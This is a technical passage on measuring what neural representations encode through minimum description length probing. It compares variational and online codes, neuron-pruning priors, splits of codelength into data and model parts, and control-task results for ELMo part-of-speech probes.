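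L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β}[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here KL(β‖α) = E_{θ∼β}[log₂(β(θ)/α(θ))] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when β equals α and positive otherwise. The file is also hypothetical, since a researcher only computes the formula.

### What one weight costs

For example, a weight might have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a distribution after training with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. On a grid with a spacing of 2⁻¹⁰, Alice uses 12.05 bits on average to send the value she drew and gets 8.73 back. The net code length, computed before rounding, is 3.33 bits. If she makes the grid 1,024 times finer, she uses 22.05 bits and gets 18.73 back, so the net length is unchanged.

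For this prior and a trained Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cost in bits is

KL = [(μ² + σ² − 1)/2 − ln σ] / ln 2.

| Trained mean | Trained standard deviation | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 9.10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.18 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A weight takes more bits to encode if it is specified more precisely or if its value is farther from the centre of the prior. A weight that doesn't affect the predictions can stay at the prior and take no bits, as in the last row.

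Training sets the precision of each weight by balancing the two terms of the codelength. Widening σ from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens the code for the weight by 0.98 bits, which reduces the total if the expected code for the labels lengthens by less than that. Suppose that moving the weight a distance d from its best value lengthens the code for the labels by ½hd² nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The best standard deviation is then 1/√(1 + h), so h = 99 gives 0.1. For a weight that affects the predictions, h grows in proportion to the number of labels, and the code for the weight lengthens by about half a bit each time the dataset doubles. This is the same ½ log₂ n as in the two-part code, but here it applies only to weights that affect the predictions.

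### A prior that removes whole neurons

An unneeded weight usually takes more bits to encode than the last row of the table suggests. If it connects to a neuron that the probe uses, a standard deviation of 1 would add noise to the predictions, so training must keep the weight close to zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight takes 2.61 bits. A million such weights contribute nothing to the predictions but take 2.6 million bits, half the length of the uniform code for the Penn Treebank.

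A narrower prior lowers this cost but makes large, useful weights more expensive. Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, offer a way around the dilemma, and Voita and Titov adopted it for their probes. In each fully connected layer, every input neuron i has a scale zᵢ, which multiplies all the weights leaving that neuron. The weight from neuron i to neuron j is

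wᵢⱼ = zᵢ vᵢⱼ,

where the prior for vᵢⱼ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula for a single weight therefore gives the cost of vᵢⱼ. If zᵢ shrinks almost to zero, all the weights leaving the neuron shrink with it. Their vᵢⱼ can then return to the prior, where they cost nothing, because the tiny scale suppresses their noise.

The prior for the scale must allow very small values to be encoded in few bits. One choice is the log-uniform prior, whose density at a scale z is proportional to 1/|z|, so it gives the range from 0.001 to 0.01 the same weight as the range from 1 to 10. Training fits a Gaussian for each scale, with its own mean and variance, and the scale's code length depends only on r, the variance divided by the squared mean. By Louizos and colleagues' approximate formula, a scale whose standard deviation is 1% of its mean (r = 0.0001) takes 7.6 bits, and one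 whose standard deviation is as large as its mean (r = 1) takes 0.6 bits. As r grows further, the code length approaches zero.

After training, the researcher removes every neuron whose r exceeds a threshold. Louizos and colleagues set the threshold by eye, since the values of r usually fall into two clearly separate groups. Removing a neuron also makes its incoming weights in the previous layer redundant. On MNIST, their method reduced a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to 278 inputs and hidden layers of 98 and 13. About 11% of the weights remained, at 8 to 14 bits each, and the test error rose from 1.6% to 1.8%. In a probe, the remaining neurons are a second indication of how complicated the rule for the labels is, and Voita and Titov use them to compare real labels with control tasks.

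The log-uniform prior is not a probability distribution, as Louizos and colleagues acknowledge, because its density integrates to infinity. No code therefore corresponds to it. The approximate formula omits the constant that a genuine distribution would supply, and sets the codelength of a completely noisy scale to zero. If Alice and Bob used a genuine distribution by limiting the scales to magnitudes between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶, each scale would take about 2.8 bits more than the formula gives. A probe with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has 3,024 scales, so its codelength would be about 8.5 kilobits longer.

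This constant is small compared with a codelength of several hundred kilobits, but Voita and Titov's variational code for the parts of speech in ELMo's first layer is only 85 kilobits long, and they do not say which prior they used. The constant is the same for every representation probed with the same architecture, so it does not affect their ranking. It does affect the ratios between their codelengths and any comparison with the online code. Louizos and colleagues also provide a half-Cauchy prior for the scales, which is a proper distribution and also prunes neurons. It is the safer choice when the codelength itself is the result.

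### Changing an ordinary probe

Ullrich and Louizos (2017), in *Tutorial BayesianCompressionForDL*, supply ready-made layers for the log-uniform version. Converting an ordinary probe involves three changes.

First, each layer replaces every weight with a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of trained parameters, and adds a mean and a variance for the scale of each input neuron. The layer then computes the mean and variance of each output and samples from that distribution. Sampling the outputs instead of the individual weights makes the gradients less noisy.

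The loss becomes the average cross-entropy plus KL/N, where N is the number of training labels. It is easy to divide by the batch size by mistake. With a batch size of 128 and 60,000 labels, this would make the KL term about 469 times too large, and the probe would probably prune nearly all its weights. After training, the codelength in bits is N times the loss, divided by ln 2. The weights must stay noisy during this calculation because the formula averages over β. Replacing them with their means would give the label codelength for a different probe. Averaging several random draws makes the estimate steadier, although Blier and Ollivier used only one.

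Training also takes longer because pruning takes time. Voita and Titov train their part-of-speech probes for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate. Louizos and colleagues start with very little noise, so that every neuron is active at first. For their largest image network, they also raise the weight of the KL term gradually over the first 100 epochs, because using its full weight from the start can trap training in a poor solution. The final codelength has to include the KL term in full, whatever the schedule.

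Training for a fixed number of epochs requires no development labels to decide when to stop, an advantage that Graves also lists. A variational probe can match the class-frequency code by pruning all its neurons and learning only the constant for each class, which takes a few hundred bits for 45 tags. A codelength well above the class-frequency code is therefore a sign that training has failed, whatever the representation contains.

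### The codelength that both codes approximate

Both codes approximate the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that the probes give the labels, averaged over the prior. Suppose that the probe family has only three members, which ignore the representation and give the label "noun" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The prior gives each probe a probability of 1/3. If Alice has to send the labels "noun, noun, other", the three probes give this sequence probabilities of 3/64, 8/64 and 9/64. The average is 20/192, or 0.104, so a code based on the evidence takes −log₂ 0.104 = 3.26 bits.

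Alice can reach the same length one label at a time. Before the first label, the three probes' average probability for noun is 1/2. Seeing a noun makes the third probe more credible, and the weighted average for another noun rises to 7/12. After two nouns, the probability of "other" is 5/14. The product of 1/2, 7/12 and 5/14 is again 0.104. This is no coincidence, since by the chain rule of probability

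p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x).

The length of an online code would therefore equal −log₂ of the evidence if, before each label, the code averaged the predictions of all possible probes, weighted by their posterior probability given the earlier labels.

The connection to the variational code comes from Bayes' rule. The posterior, the credibility of each probe after all the labels, equals α(θ) times the probability that the probe gives the labels, divided by the evidence. Substituting this into the variational formula gives

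L_var = −log₂ p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) + KL(β‖posterior).

(Blier and Ollivier print the two distributions in the last term in the reverse order.) The variational code is never shorter than the evidence code, and the two have equal length only if β is the exact posterior. In the example, the posterior probabilities are 3/20, 8/20 and 9/20, and using them as β gives 3.26 bits. If β puts all its probability on the third probe, Alice uses 1.58 bits to name it and 2.83 for the labels, or 4.42 in total when summed before rounding. This is a two-part code, in which Alice has no choice of weights and so gets no bits back. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also describes two-part codes as generally suboptimal.

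*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) treats description length and evidence as equivalent for probabilistic models, and uses the evidence to choose probes. The equivalence is exact only for the ideal code. Practical online codes use a single trained probe instead of a weighted average and retrain it at only a few points, both of which usually lengthen the code. But ordinary training may find a probe that predicts better than the Bayesian average under the agreed prior, so an online code can be shorter than the evidence code. No theorem establishes that one of the two practical codes is always shorter.

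### Where the two codes agree and disagree

Blier and Ollivier found that the variational code was much longer than the online code on images. Their main table gives 22.2 kilobits for the variational code and 4.10 for the online code on MNIST, and 89.0 and 45.3 on CIFAR-10. (Their text and a second table put the variational figure for MNIST at 24.1.) They found this surprising because variational training is supposed to minimise the codelength directly.

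Voita and Titov, by contrast, found that the variational code for parts of speech in the Penn Treebank was 6% to 11% shorter than the online code at each of ELMo's three layers. They also computed both codes for seven other datasets, which cover, among them, phrase types, grammatical dependencies between words, semantic roles such as agent, and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word layer, which ignores context.

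| Property and ELMo layer | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase types, layer 1 | 603 | 570 |
| Dependencies, layer 1 | 80 | 74 |
| Semantic roles, layer 1 | 228 | 212 |
| Coreference, layer 1 | 50.3 | 51 |
| Relations, layer 0 | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| Relations, layer 1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Relations, layer 2 | 8.4 | 8.6 |

Across the seven datasets and three layers, the online codelength was within 15% of the variational one in 20 of 21 cases. The exception was relation classification at layer 0, where it was 38% longer.

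The two codes can give similar totals but rank layers differently. For relations, layer 1 has a shorter variational code than layer 2 but a longer online code. The same is true for named entities, where layers 1 and 2 take 27 and 30 kilobits with the variational code, and 27 and 26 with the online code. These gaps are too small to put much trust in either order. The codes disagree more seriously on coreference at layer 2. The variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for one with random weights (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained network (55 against 65).

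The contrast with the image results is partly due to Blier and Ollivier choosing the best network for each code separately. Their online codes came from convolutional networks with 8 and 13 convolutional layers, the larger of them trained with altered copies of the images. Of the networks they tried, much smaller ones gave the shortest variational codes. The gap therefore reflects the networks as well as the codes, whereas Voita and Titov gave both codes the same starting architecture.

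Blier and Ollivier suggest that training may have found a poor β, or that independent Gaussians may be too crude to approximate the posterior. Either would enlarge the KL gap. Voita and Titov's weights are also independent once the scales are fixed, so independence alone cannot explain the different findings. It could enlarge the gap more in a deep image network, where many layers of weights must fit together, than in a probe with two hidden layers.

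The prior is another possible explanation. Blier and Ollivier doubt that it matters much, because several Gaussian priors gave them similar results. But they did not report trying a prior that can switch off whole neurons, and Voita and Titov speculate that the particular variational method was the problem. Results from Louizos and colleagues suggest that a better prior would not have closed the gap on MNIST. They compressed a convolutional network by a factor of 771, with a test error of 1.0%. The original network has about 430,000 weights, so the compressed weights take roughly 18 kilobits. That is far less than the 400 kilobits or more that Blier and Ollivier list for an earlier compression method, but still over four times the length of their entire online code. The comparison is only suggestive, because a variational codelength could be shorter than the stored file, which gets no bits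 back.

The most plausible explanation is that probing is an easier problem for the variational code. An image classifier has to learn useful features from pixels, which requires many fairly precise weights. A probe starts with features that a trained network has already learned, so it often needs only a few neurons. If so, the close agreement holds for properties that a small probe can extract, but it may not hold for harder ones. Neither paper compares both kinds of prior on the same network and labels, which would settle the question.

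The exception at layer 0 probably has a different cause, the size of the dataset. The first online probe had only about seven examples to train on, so the early blocks took many bits to encode. The variational code avoids this by using all the labels at once. It can also shorten the code by leaving out weights that would take more bits to encode than they save, though this lowers accuracy somewhat. At layer 0, the variational probe classified only 48.8% of the relations correctly, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary probe. Blier and Ollivier saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, reporting test accuracies of 66.5% for the variational network and 93.3% for the online one.

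Even the direction of this exception is uncertain. The relation probe starts with 2,816 scales, so if Voita and Titov used the log-uniform prior, limiting its range as described above would add about 8 kilobits, more than the 4.4-kilobit difference between the two codes. A better-designed prior would add less, but we can't treat 11.5 kilobits as an exact codelength until we know the prior.

### Choosing a code

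For most studies, the online code is the better default. It is easier to implement, and a researcher can see how many bits each block adds to the total codelength. The variational code requires new layers and a prior, and a poor result may reflect failed optimisation rather than the representation.

The online code usually takes less computation as well, despite its repeated training. Most of the training sets in Voita and Titov's schedule are small, so training all ten probes for 50 epochs each takes only about 50 passes through the full data. A variational probe trained for 200 epochs takes 200 passes, and each of its layers performs two matrix multiplications instead of one. It therefore needs about eight times as much computation, though this is often still feasible for a small probe on stored representations.

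The variational code is worth the trouble when the researcher wants to know how large a probe the property requires, because the method produces a pruned architecture along with the codelength. It also suits datasets that are too small to divide into blocks or have no labels to spare for a development set. In those cases the prior should be a proper probability distribution, and the study should report the accuracy of the variational probe itself, because an ordinary probe's accuracy may be several points higher.

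A comparison should use the same code for every representation. The two codes can give codelengths that differ by 10% or more for the same layer, so comparing one layer's variational codelength with another's online codelength could mistake a difference between the codes for a difference between the layers. If both codes are available for every representation, a conclusion that holds under both is stronger than one that holds under only one.

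## Separating the quality of a probe from the effort of extraction

A codelength combines how well the finished probe predicts the labels with how much effort it takes to obtain that probe. Two representations can therefore have similar codelengths even if one yields a more accurate probe that is harder to obtain. With either code, a researcher can divide the total into a data part, the bits Alice needs to send the labels once Bob has the trained probe, and a model part, the remaining bits. Voita and Titov interpret the data part as the quality of the probe and the model part as the "amount of effort" needed to achieve it.

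### Dividing each code

The variational codelength already has two terms. The model term, KL(β‖α), is the number of bits for the weights, and the data term is the expected number of bits for the labels. When Blier and Ollivier trained a variational network on the true MNIST labels, the weights accounted for about half of the codelength.

The online code has no separate term for the weights, because Alice never sends any. To split it, the researcher trains one more probe, p_S, on all n labels and measures its loss on those same labels:

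L_data = −Σ log₂ p_S(yᵢ | xᵢ), with i running from 1 to n,

L_model = L_online − L_data.

Blier and Ollivier reason that L_online is the number of bits needed to send Bob the labels if he doesn't know the final probe, and L_data is the number needed if he does, so the difference is the information that the final probe contains about the labels. The final probe isn't used in the transmission, and training it roughly doubles the computation under a doubling schedule.

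In the worked example with 1,600 labels, suppose the final probe has a loss of 0.18 bits per label for A and 0.20 for B. A third representation, C, has a constant loss of 0.6 bits per label from the second block onward.

| Representation | Final loss, bits per label | Data part, bits | Model part, bits | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 288 | 392 | 680 |
| B | 0.20 | 320 | 860 | 1,180 |
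| C | 0.60 | 960 | 140 | 1,100 |

The final probes for A and B are almost equally good, but B's model part is more than twice as large. C's final loss is three times B's, yet its total is 80 bits shorter because its probe reaches its best loss at once. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a representation like C that consists of a noisy copy of the label. If the copy were wrong 9.4% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other three classes, a probe would need only a few examples to reach a loss of about 0.6 bits per label, and no probe could do better.

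The total thus trades quality against effort, bit for bit. This suits Alice, who only wants a short message, but it may not suit a researcher who wants to know how much a representation reveals about the labels. The balance between the two parts also depends on the size of the dataset. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats the length of the model part as fixed and the length of the data part as growing with every label, so C's lead over B may not last as the dataset grows. A study should therefore report both parts, together with the learning curve.

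Whitney and colleagues' MNIST experiments include a real case like that of B and C. The researchers compared raw pixels with the compressed vectors of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. With 31,936 labelled images, the autoencoder's vectors had a shorter codelength than the pixels (4,898 nats against 5,002), but the probe's loss on held-out images was higher with them (0.13 nats per label against 0.10). Multiplying each loss by the number of images gives a data part of about 4,150 nats for the autoencoder and 3,190 for the pixels, which leaves model parts of about 750 and 1,810.

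Voita and Titov's part-of-speech results for ELMo show a difference in quality rather than effort. With 474,838 labels, the codelength of the word layer is about 40,000 nats longer than that of layer 1. Held-out loss is 0.17 nats per label at the word layer and 0.08 at layer 1, a difference large enough to explain the entire gap. They also find that the data part of the codelength is much larger at the word layer. They explain that vectors that ignore context hold less information about the labels, and that no amount of effort can recover the missing information.

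### The area above the final loss

When loss is plotted against the number of labels sent, the codelength is the area under the curve. A horizontal line at the height of the final loss divides this area in two. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) explains that the area below the line is the data part of the codelength, and the area between the line and the curve is the model part.

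The five blocks contribute 182, 82, 64, 48 and 16 bits to the model part for A, and 180, 160, 240, 240 and 40 bits for B. The two parts alone would not show which blocks account for B's extra effort, which is one reason to publish the curve as well.

The model part also depends on the size of the first block, so model parts, like totals, are comparable only under the same schedule. Nearly half of A's model part and all of C's come from labels that Alice sends before she trains any probe. If C's probe needed only ten labels to reach its final loss, a first block of ten labels would reduce its model part from 140 bits to 14.

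Researchers often plot learning curves with the number of labels on a logarithmic scale, which makes areas on the graph misleading. Each doubling takes up the same width, so equal gaps between two curves look the same size in the second block and the last. In the worked example, the gap in the last block would add eight times as many bits.

### What counts as effort

Effort here is measured in bits, not computing time. In the variational code, the model part is large if many weights need precise values. In the online code, it is large if the probe needs many labels before it predicts well. Voita and Titov argue that the model part in both codes reflects the strength of the regularity connecting representations to labels. Their results fit this view, since with both codes the model part is several times larger for control tasks than for real parts of speech.

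Classical statistics gives a reason to expect the connection. Each parameter of a well-behaved model adds ½ log₂ n bits to a two-part code. The same bits appear in the online code, where they build up label by label. With d parameters, the k-th label adds about d/(2k ln 2) bits, so the number of labels needed to get within a given distance of the model's best possible loss is proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 10 parameters gets within 0.07 bits per label of its best possible loss after 100 labels, while one with 1,000 parameters needs 10,000.

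Neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind this result, but something like logarithmic growth still occurs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, estimated how much useful information networks had learned from various datasets. After a short initial phase, the amount grew roughly in proportion to log n and then levelled off. But needing few examples doesn't imply needing only a small probe, or vice versa.

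Whitney and colleagues give the example of a representation made of d zeros and ones, where the label is whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Stating the rule takes only d bits, one for each position, and ordinary linear algebra can recover it from slightly more than d examples. A probe that learns by gradient descent may need far more, because no single position helps predict the label when the label depends on several. The online code would then be long even though a small probe could express the rule.

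The reverse can happen when the labels form well-separated clusters. A very wide probe may learn them from a few examples, which makes the model part of the online code small. But if the prior cannot prune neurons, the variational code still includes bits for each unneeded weight.

A small model part isn't always a good sign, either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures the area above the final loss for networks that predict cellular automata, rows of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. Under one rule, the model part was small because there was little to learn, and the network quickly learned to predict the outcome. Under another, it was small because the network could learn nothing, and its predictions never improved. Only the data part distinguishes these two cases. A third rule, which the network learned slowly and partially, gave a large model part. An all-zero representation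 would have a small model part and a data part close to the class-frequency codelength.

Effort also depends on the probe's training settings. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a high learning rate may lead to a better final model but worse predictions during training. The settings should therefore be the same for every representation in a comparison.

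### What happens when the probe memorises

A weakness of the online split is that it depends on when the final probe stops training, which does not affect the total. Suppose that B's final probe trains for longer and memorises nearly all of its 1,600 labels, so that its training loss falls from 0.20 to 0.01 bits per label. The data part shrinks from 320 bits to 16 and the model part grows from 860 to 1,164, although the representation is the same. The total is still 1,180 bits because Alice never uses the final probe to send anything.

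With random labels, the two codes can even split the codelength between data and model in opposite ways. If 1,600 labels are drawn at random from four equally likely classes, either code will almost certainly need about 3,200 bits or more. In the variational code, the weights stay at the prior, as in Blier and Ollivier's experiment with random labels, so nearly all the codelength is in the data part. In the online code, a large final probe can memorise the labels, which puts nearly all the codelength in the model part. Zhang and colleagues call this a "fundamental defect" of subtracting the training loss, because the result counts useful patterns and memorised noise together.

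The remedy is to measure the final probe's loss on held-out labels. Donoway and colleagues, who study the fine-tuning of language models, define the model part as the online codelength minus n times the held-out loss. If the final probe for the random labels does no better or worse than guessing, its held-out loss is 2 bits per label and the model part is zero. They assume that memorisation leaves the loss at this level, but a probe that has memorised random labels is often overconfident about new ones, which raises the held-out loss and can make the model part negative. A clearly negative value is a sign that the final probe has overfitted.

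The two versions of the model part differ by a simple amount:

model part with training loss = model part with held-out loss + n × (held-out loss − training loss).

If the memorising probe for B had a held-out loss of 0.23 bits per label, its 1,164 bits would consist of 812 bits of effort that improved predictions on new data and 352 bits of memorisation. Reporting both losses shows this difference. However, using the held-out loss means that the split no longer literally divides the bits Alice sent, because n times the held-out loss is the expected code length of n new labels, not of the ones she sent.

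Researchers without spare labels can use the loss on the last block as an approximation, since the probe that encodes that block has not trained on it. For A, this loss is 0.20 bits per label, which gives a data part of 320 bits and a model part of 360. The approximation slightly overstates the data part because the probe has trained on only half of the labels.

### Is the model part the size of the probe?

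Every bit of an online code encodes a label, but some of those bits can also be seen as describing the probe. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for the split that uses training loss. They show that the model part is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The code for the weights is based on how often training would produce them if the inputs stayed the same and the labels varied. The variational method instead uses Gaussian or sparse priors, so its model part need not be the same size.

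The proof also requires the final network to fit its training labels well without memorising them so thoroughly that the labels can be identified from the weights. Three of the 99 networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 fitted so badly that the model part was negative. For the other 96, and for 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the model part closely tracked the gap between training and test performance, with correlations above 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Part of this agreement is arithmetic, because the training-loss version includes the gap in loss multiplied by n, as the equation above shows.

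*From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that the total and the data part are each only upper bounds on the shortest possible description, so their difference, the model part, is not a bound. This estimate was typically several times larger than the length of an explicit code for the network, though the two correlated well across similar datasets. The model part is therefore safer to use for ranking representations than as a literal size.

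Marty and colleagues provide evidence that the split is useful despite these problems. They trained networks on images in which the shape of a digit, its colour and a watermark all helped predict the label. For each feature alone, they estimated the model part with an online code and the code length per label from held-out data. They used these estimates to predict how many training examples a network would need before it switched from relying on one feature to another. The predicted and observed numbers correlated at 0.976.

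### Comparing effort at equal quality

C's model part is 140 bits and A's is 392, but C's probe is much worse. Whitney and colleagues avoid such unequal comparisons by fixing a target loss in advance. Their surplus description length is the area between the learning curve and the target, counted only where the curve is above the target. With a target of 0.3 bits per label, the surplus is 280 bits for A and 740 for B. C does not reach the target within 1,600 labels, so we know only that its surplus is at least 620 bits.

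A simpler version of the measure counts the labels a probe needs to reach the target, which is 400 for A and 800 for B in the worked example. Both versions depend on the chosen target, and Whitney and colleagues suggest taking it from the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data. In their MNIST experiment, with a target of 0.1 nats per label, the surplus for raw pixels was 1,837 nats. The autoencoder's total had been shorter, but its probe had not reached the target, so they could report only that its surplus was more than 1,704 nats.

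## Checking the result against control tasks

A probe can achieve a short codelength by finding a pattern for parts of speech or by memorising the usual tag of each word. Control tasks help distinguish the two because their tags are random, so a probe can only memorise them. If the real labels take far fewer bits to encode than the control labels, memorisation cannot explain the whole result.

### Building a control task

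Hewitt and Liang assign each word type a random tag, drawn according to the tag frequencies of the real corpus, so common tags stay roughly as common. For example, "walk" might be tagged as a determiner in every sentence and "walks" as a preposition. No network can have learned these tags in advance, but a probe can learn them if it can identify a word from its representation.

No probe can score 100% on held-out text, since it cannot learn the tag of a word that never occurs in the training data. The ceiling is the share of test words whose type also occurs in the training data, plus correct guesses on the rest. In the Penn Treebank experiments of *TnT*, a statistical part-of-speech tagger, 2.9% of test words were absent from the training data. Those experiments split the corpus at random, so the figure is only a guide, but it suggests a ceiling slightly above 97%.

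Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for several kinds of probes on ELMo's first contextual layer (layer 1).

| Probe | Real tags, % | Control tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
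| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

(A rank-10 linear probe compresses the representation to ten numbers before scoring the tags.) The six probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but their selectivity varies by a factor of eight. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend choosing a probe that is both accurate and selective. For part of speech, they obtained such probes by using smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences or weight decay, which penalises large weights, though each method worked only at some settings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it did not produce such probes. With 40% of units off, the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

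Hewitt and Liang also examined the probes' mistakes. The probe with 1,000 hidden units was better than the linear one at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspect that the larger probe separately detected that a word looked plural and that it was a proper noun, then combined the two itself. If so, a probe with low selectivity can misrepresent the network even on words it hasn't memorised.

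Selectivity is hard to compare across tasks. In dependency edge prediction, the probe must point from each word to the word it grammatically depends on. Hewitt and Liang built a second control for this task, which gives every word type one of three arbitrary rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real edges and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. But the probe has to store only 1.6 bits per word type for this control, compared with up to 5.5 bits for a choice among 45 tags, so the lower selectivity partly reflects an easier control.

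### The same test in bits

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech test with codelengths. They used the same ELMo model and Penn Treebank text, with 45 tags and 950,028 training labels. Their main probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout, which makes it one of the least selective in the table above. Their accuracies differ slightly from Hewitt and Liang's because they used the test set, while Hewitt and Liang used the development set.

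| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control, % | Variational code, real / control, kilobits | Online code, real / control, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layers 1 and 2, the probe predicts the real tags more accurately than the control tags, and the real tags also have a shorter code. The difference in codelength is much larger than the difference in accuracy. At layer 0, the probe predicts the control tags more accurately (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still have the shorter code under both methods.

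You can reproduce the published compression figures by hand if you count a kilobit as 1,024 bits. The uniform code takes 950,028 × log₂ 45 = 5,217,414 bits, or 5,095 kilobits. Dividing by the online code's 96 kilobits at layer 1 gives 53.1, which agrees with the 53.06 that Voita and Titov report. With a kilobit of 1,000 bits, the result would be 54.3. Using the wrong unit would shift every compression figure by 2.4%, which is enough to matter when a study compares its own results with published ones.

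The control tags have longer codes than the real tags at layers 0, 1 and 2. With the online code, they are 5.4 times as long at layer 1 and 6.2 times as long at layer 2. At layer 0, the ratio is only 1.7 with the online code and 1.6 with the variational code, so Voita and Titov's statement that the control codes are at least twice as long is not true there.

### Is accuracy wrong at layer 0?

Voita and Titov summarise the result at layer 0 as "MDL is correct, accuracy is not". This assumes that a good measure must always rank the real task above the control, which is doubtful at layer 0.

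Layer 0 ignores context, so every occurrence of a word has the same representation. If different words have different representations, a word's representation determines its control tag but not always its part of speech, because a word like "walk" can be a noun or a verb. *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model* reports that 36.4% of words in a Wall Street Journal corpus with 45 tags could take more than one tag, and that those words had 2.44 possible tags on average. Even an ideal probe would therefore make mistakes on the real tags at layer 0, while its only mistakes on the control tags would be on words it had not seen in training.

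The higher accuracy on the control task therefore correctly indicates that the representation determines the control labels better. Codelength instead measures how many bits Alice needs to send these 950,028 labels, including the bits that learning adds. A representation can fully determine a set of labels that still takes many bits to learn, as with the arbitrary vectors that gave each word type its own unrelated pattern.

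With enough text, the control task could even end up with the shorter codelength at layer 0. Control tags add bits mainly when a word is new or still rare, whereas ambiguous words keep adding bits to the real task however long the corpus is. Suppose that from some point on each further label took 0.25 bits for the real task and 0.15 for the control. The real task's codelength is 129 kilobits shorter, and that difference would disappear after about 1.3 million more labels. These rates are invented, but the reversal requires only that control labels eventually take fewer bits than real ones.

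The result at layer 0 shows that codelength is sensitive to how much effort memorisation takes. It doesn't show that accuracy was wrong, and judging a new measure by whether it always ranks real labels first would be a mistake.

### Why control labels compress and random labels do not

Although control tags are random, the online code compresses them by a factor of about 17 at layer 0, because each word has the same tag throughout the text.

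If each occurrence of a word had its own random tag instead, Blier and Ollivier's bound would rule out any noticeable saving. Their proof is a counting argument. Five labels from four equally likely classes can form 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, and the uniform code uses 10 bits for each. Only 127 bit strings are shorter than 7 bits (one empty string, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on up to 64 of length 6). Each string can stand for only one sequence, so at most 127 of the 1,024 sequences, or 12%, can have a message that short.

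The same argument works for any number of labels and any probe, because the representations contain no information about tags drawn independently of them. If 950,028 tags are drawn at random from 45 equally likely ones, the chance of saving more than 21 bits out of 5.2 million is below one in a million. If some tags are more likely than others, the probe's code can't be shorter on average than the class-frequency code.

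For a control task, one counts the possible lookup tables rather than the possible label sequences. With V word types and 45 tags, there are 45^V tables, so sending one takes V × log₂ 45 bits if all tags are equally likely. *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2016) gives 23,815 word types for the Penn Treebank training text, so the table takes about 131,000 bits, or 128 kilobits. This estimate is rough. The count leaves out most words that occur only once, and adding their entries would make the table larger. But an entry takes fewer than 5.5 bits on average when the tags follow the uneven frequencies of the real corpus.

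The measured control codes are much longer than 128 kilobits. Even at layer 0, the online code is 302 kilobits long. The missing rare words probably account for part of the gap. The rest comes from the probe, a neural network that has to learn the table from examples, whereas the 128-kilobit figure assumes the table is written down directly. The probe may need several examples of a word before it predicts the tag with confidence.

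If the control tags are the same for every layer, so is the table matching words to tags, and the table cannot be the reason the online control code grows from 302 kilobits at layer 0 to 717 at layer 2. The additional 415 kilobits must come from the difficulty of identifying a word from a vector that also reflects its context.

### What the control says about a layer

Control results therefore depend on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by giving each word a random part of speech and training the same probes on trained and untrained copies of the language model GPT-2. A two-layer probe scored 69.6% on the control tags with the trained copy and 45.7% with the untrained one. A linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%, respectively. Each probe trained for only one pass through the data, so longer training might narrow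 these gaps.

Ranking layers by selectivity can give a different order from ranking them by the codelength of the real tags. In Voita and Titov's results, selectivity is −2.6 points at layer 0, 5.6 at layer 1 and 7.9 at layer 2. The ratio of control to real codelength gives the same order, at 1.7, 5.4 and 6.2 for the online code. But the codelength of the real tags alone is shortest at layer 1 (96 kilobits), followed by layer 2 (115) and layer 0 (173).

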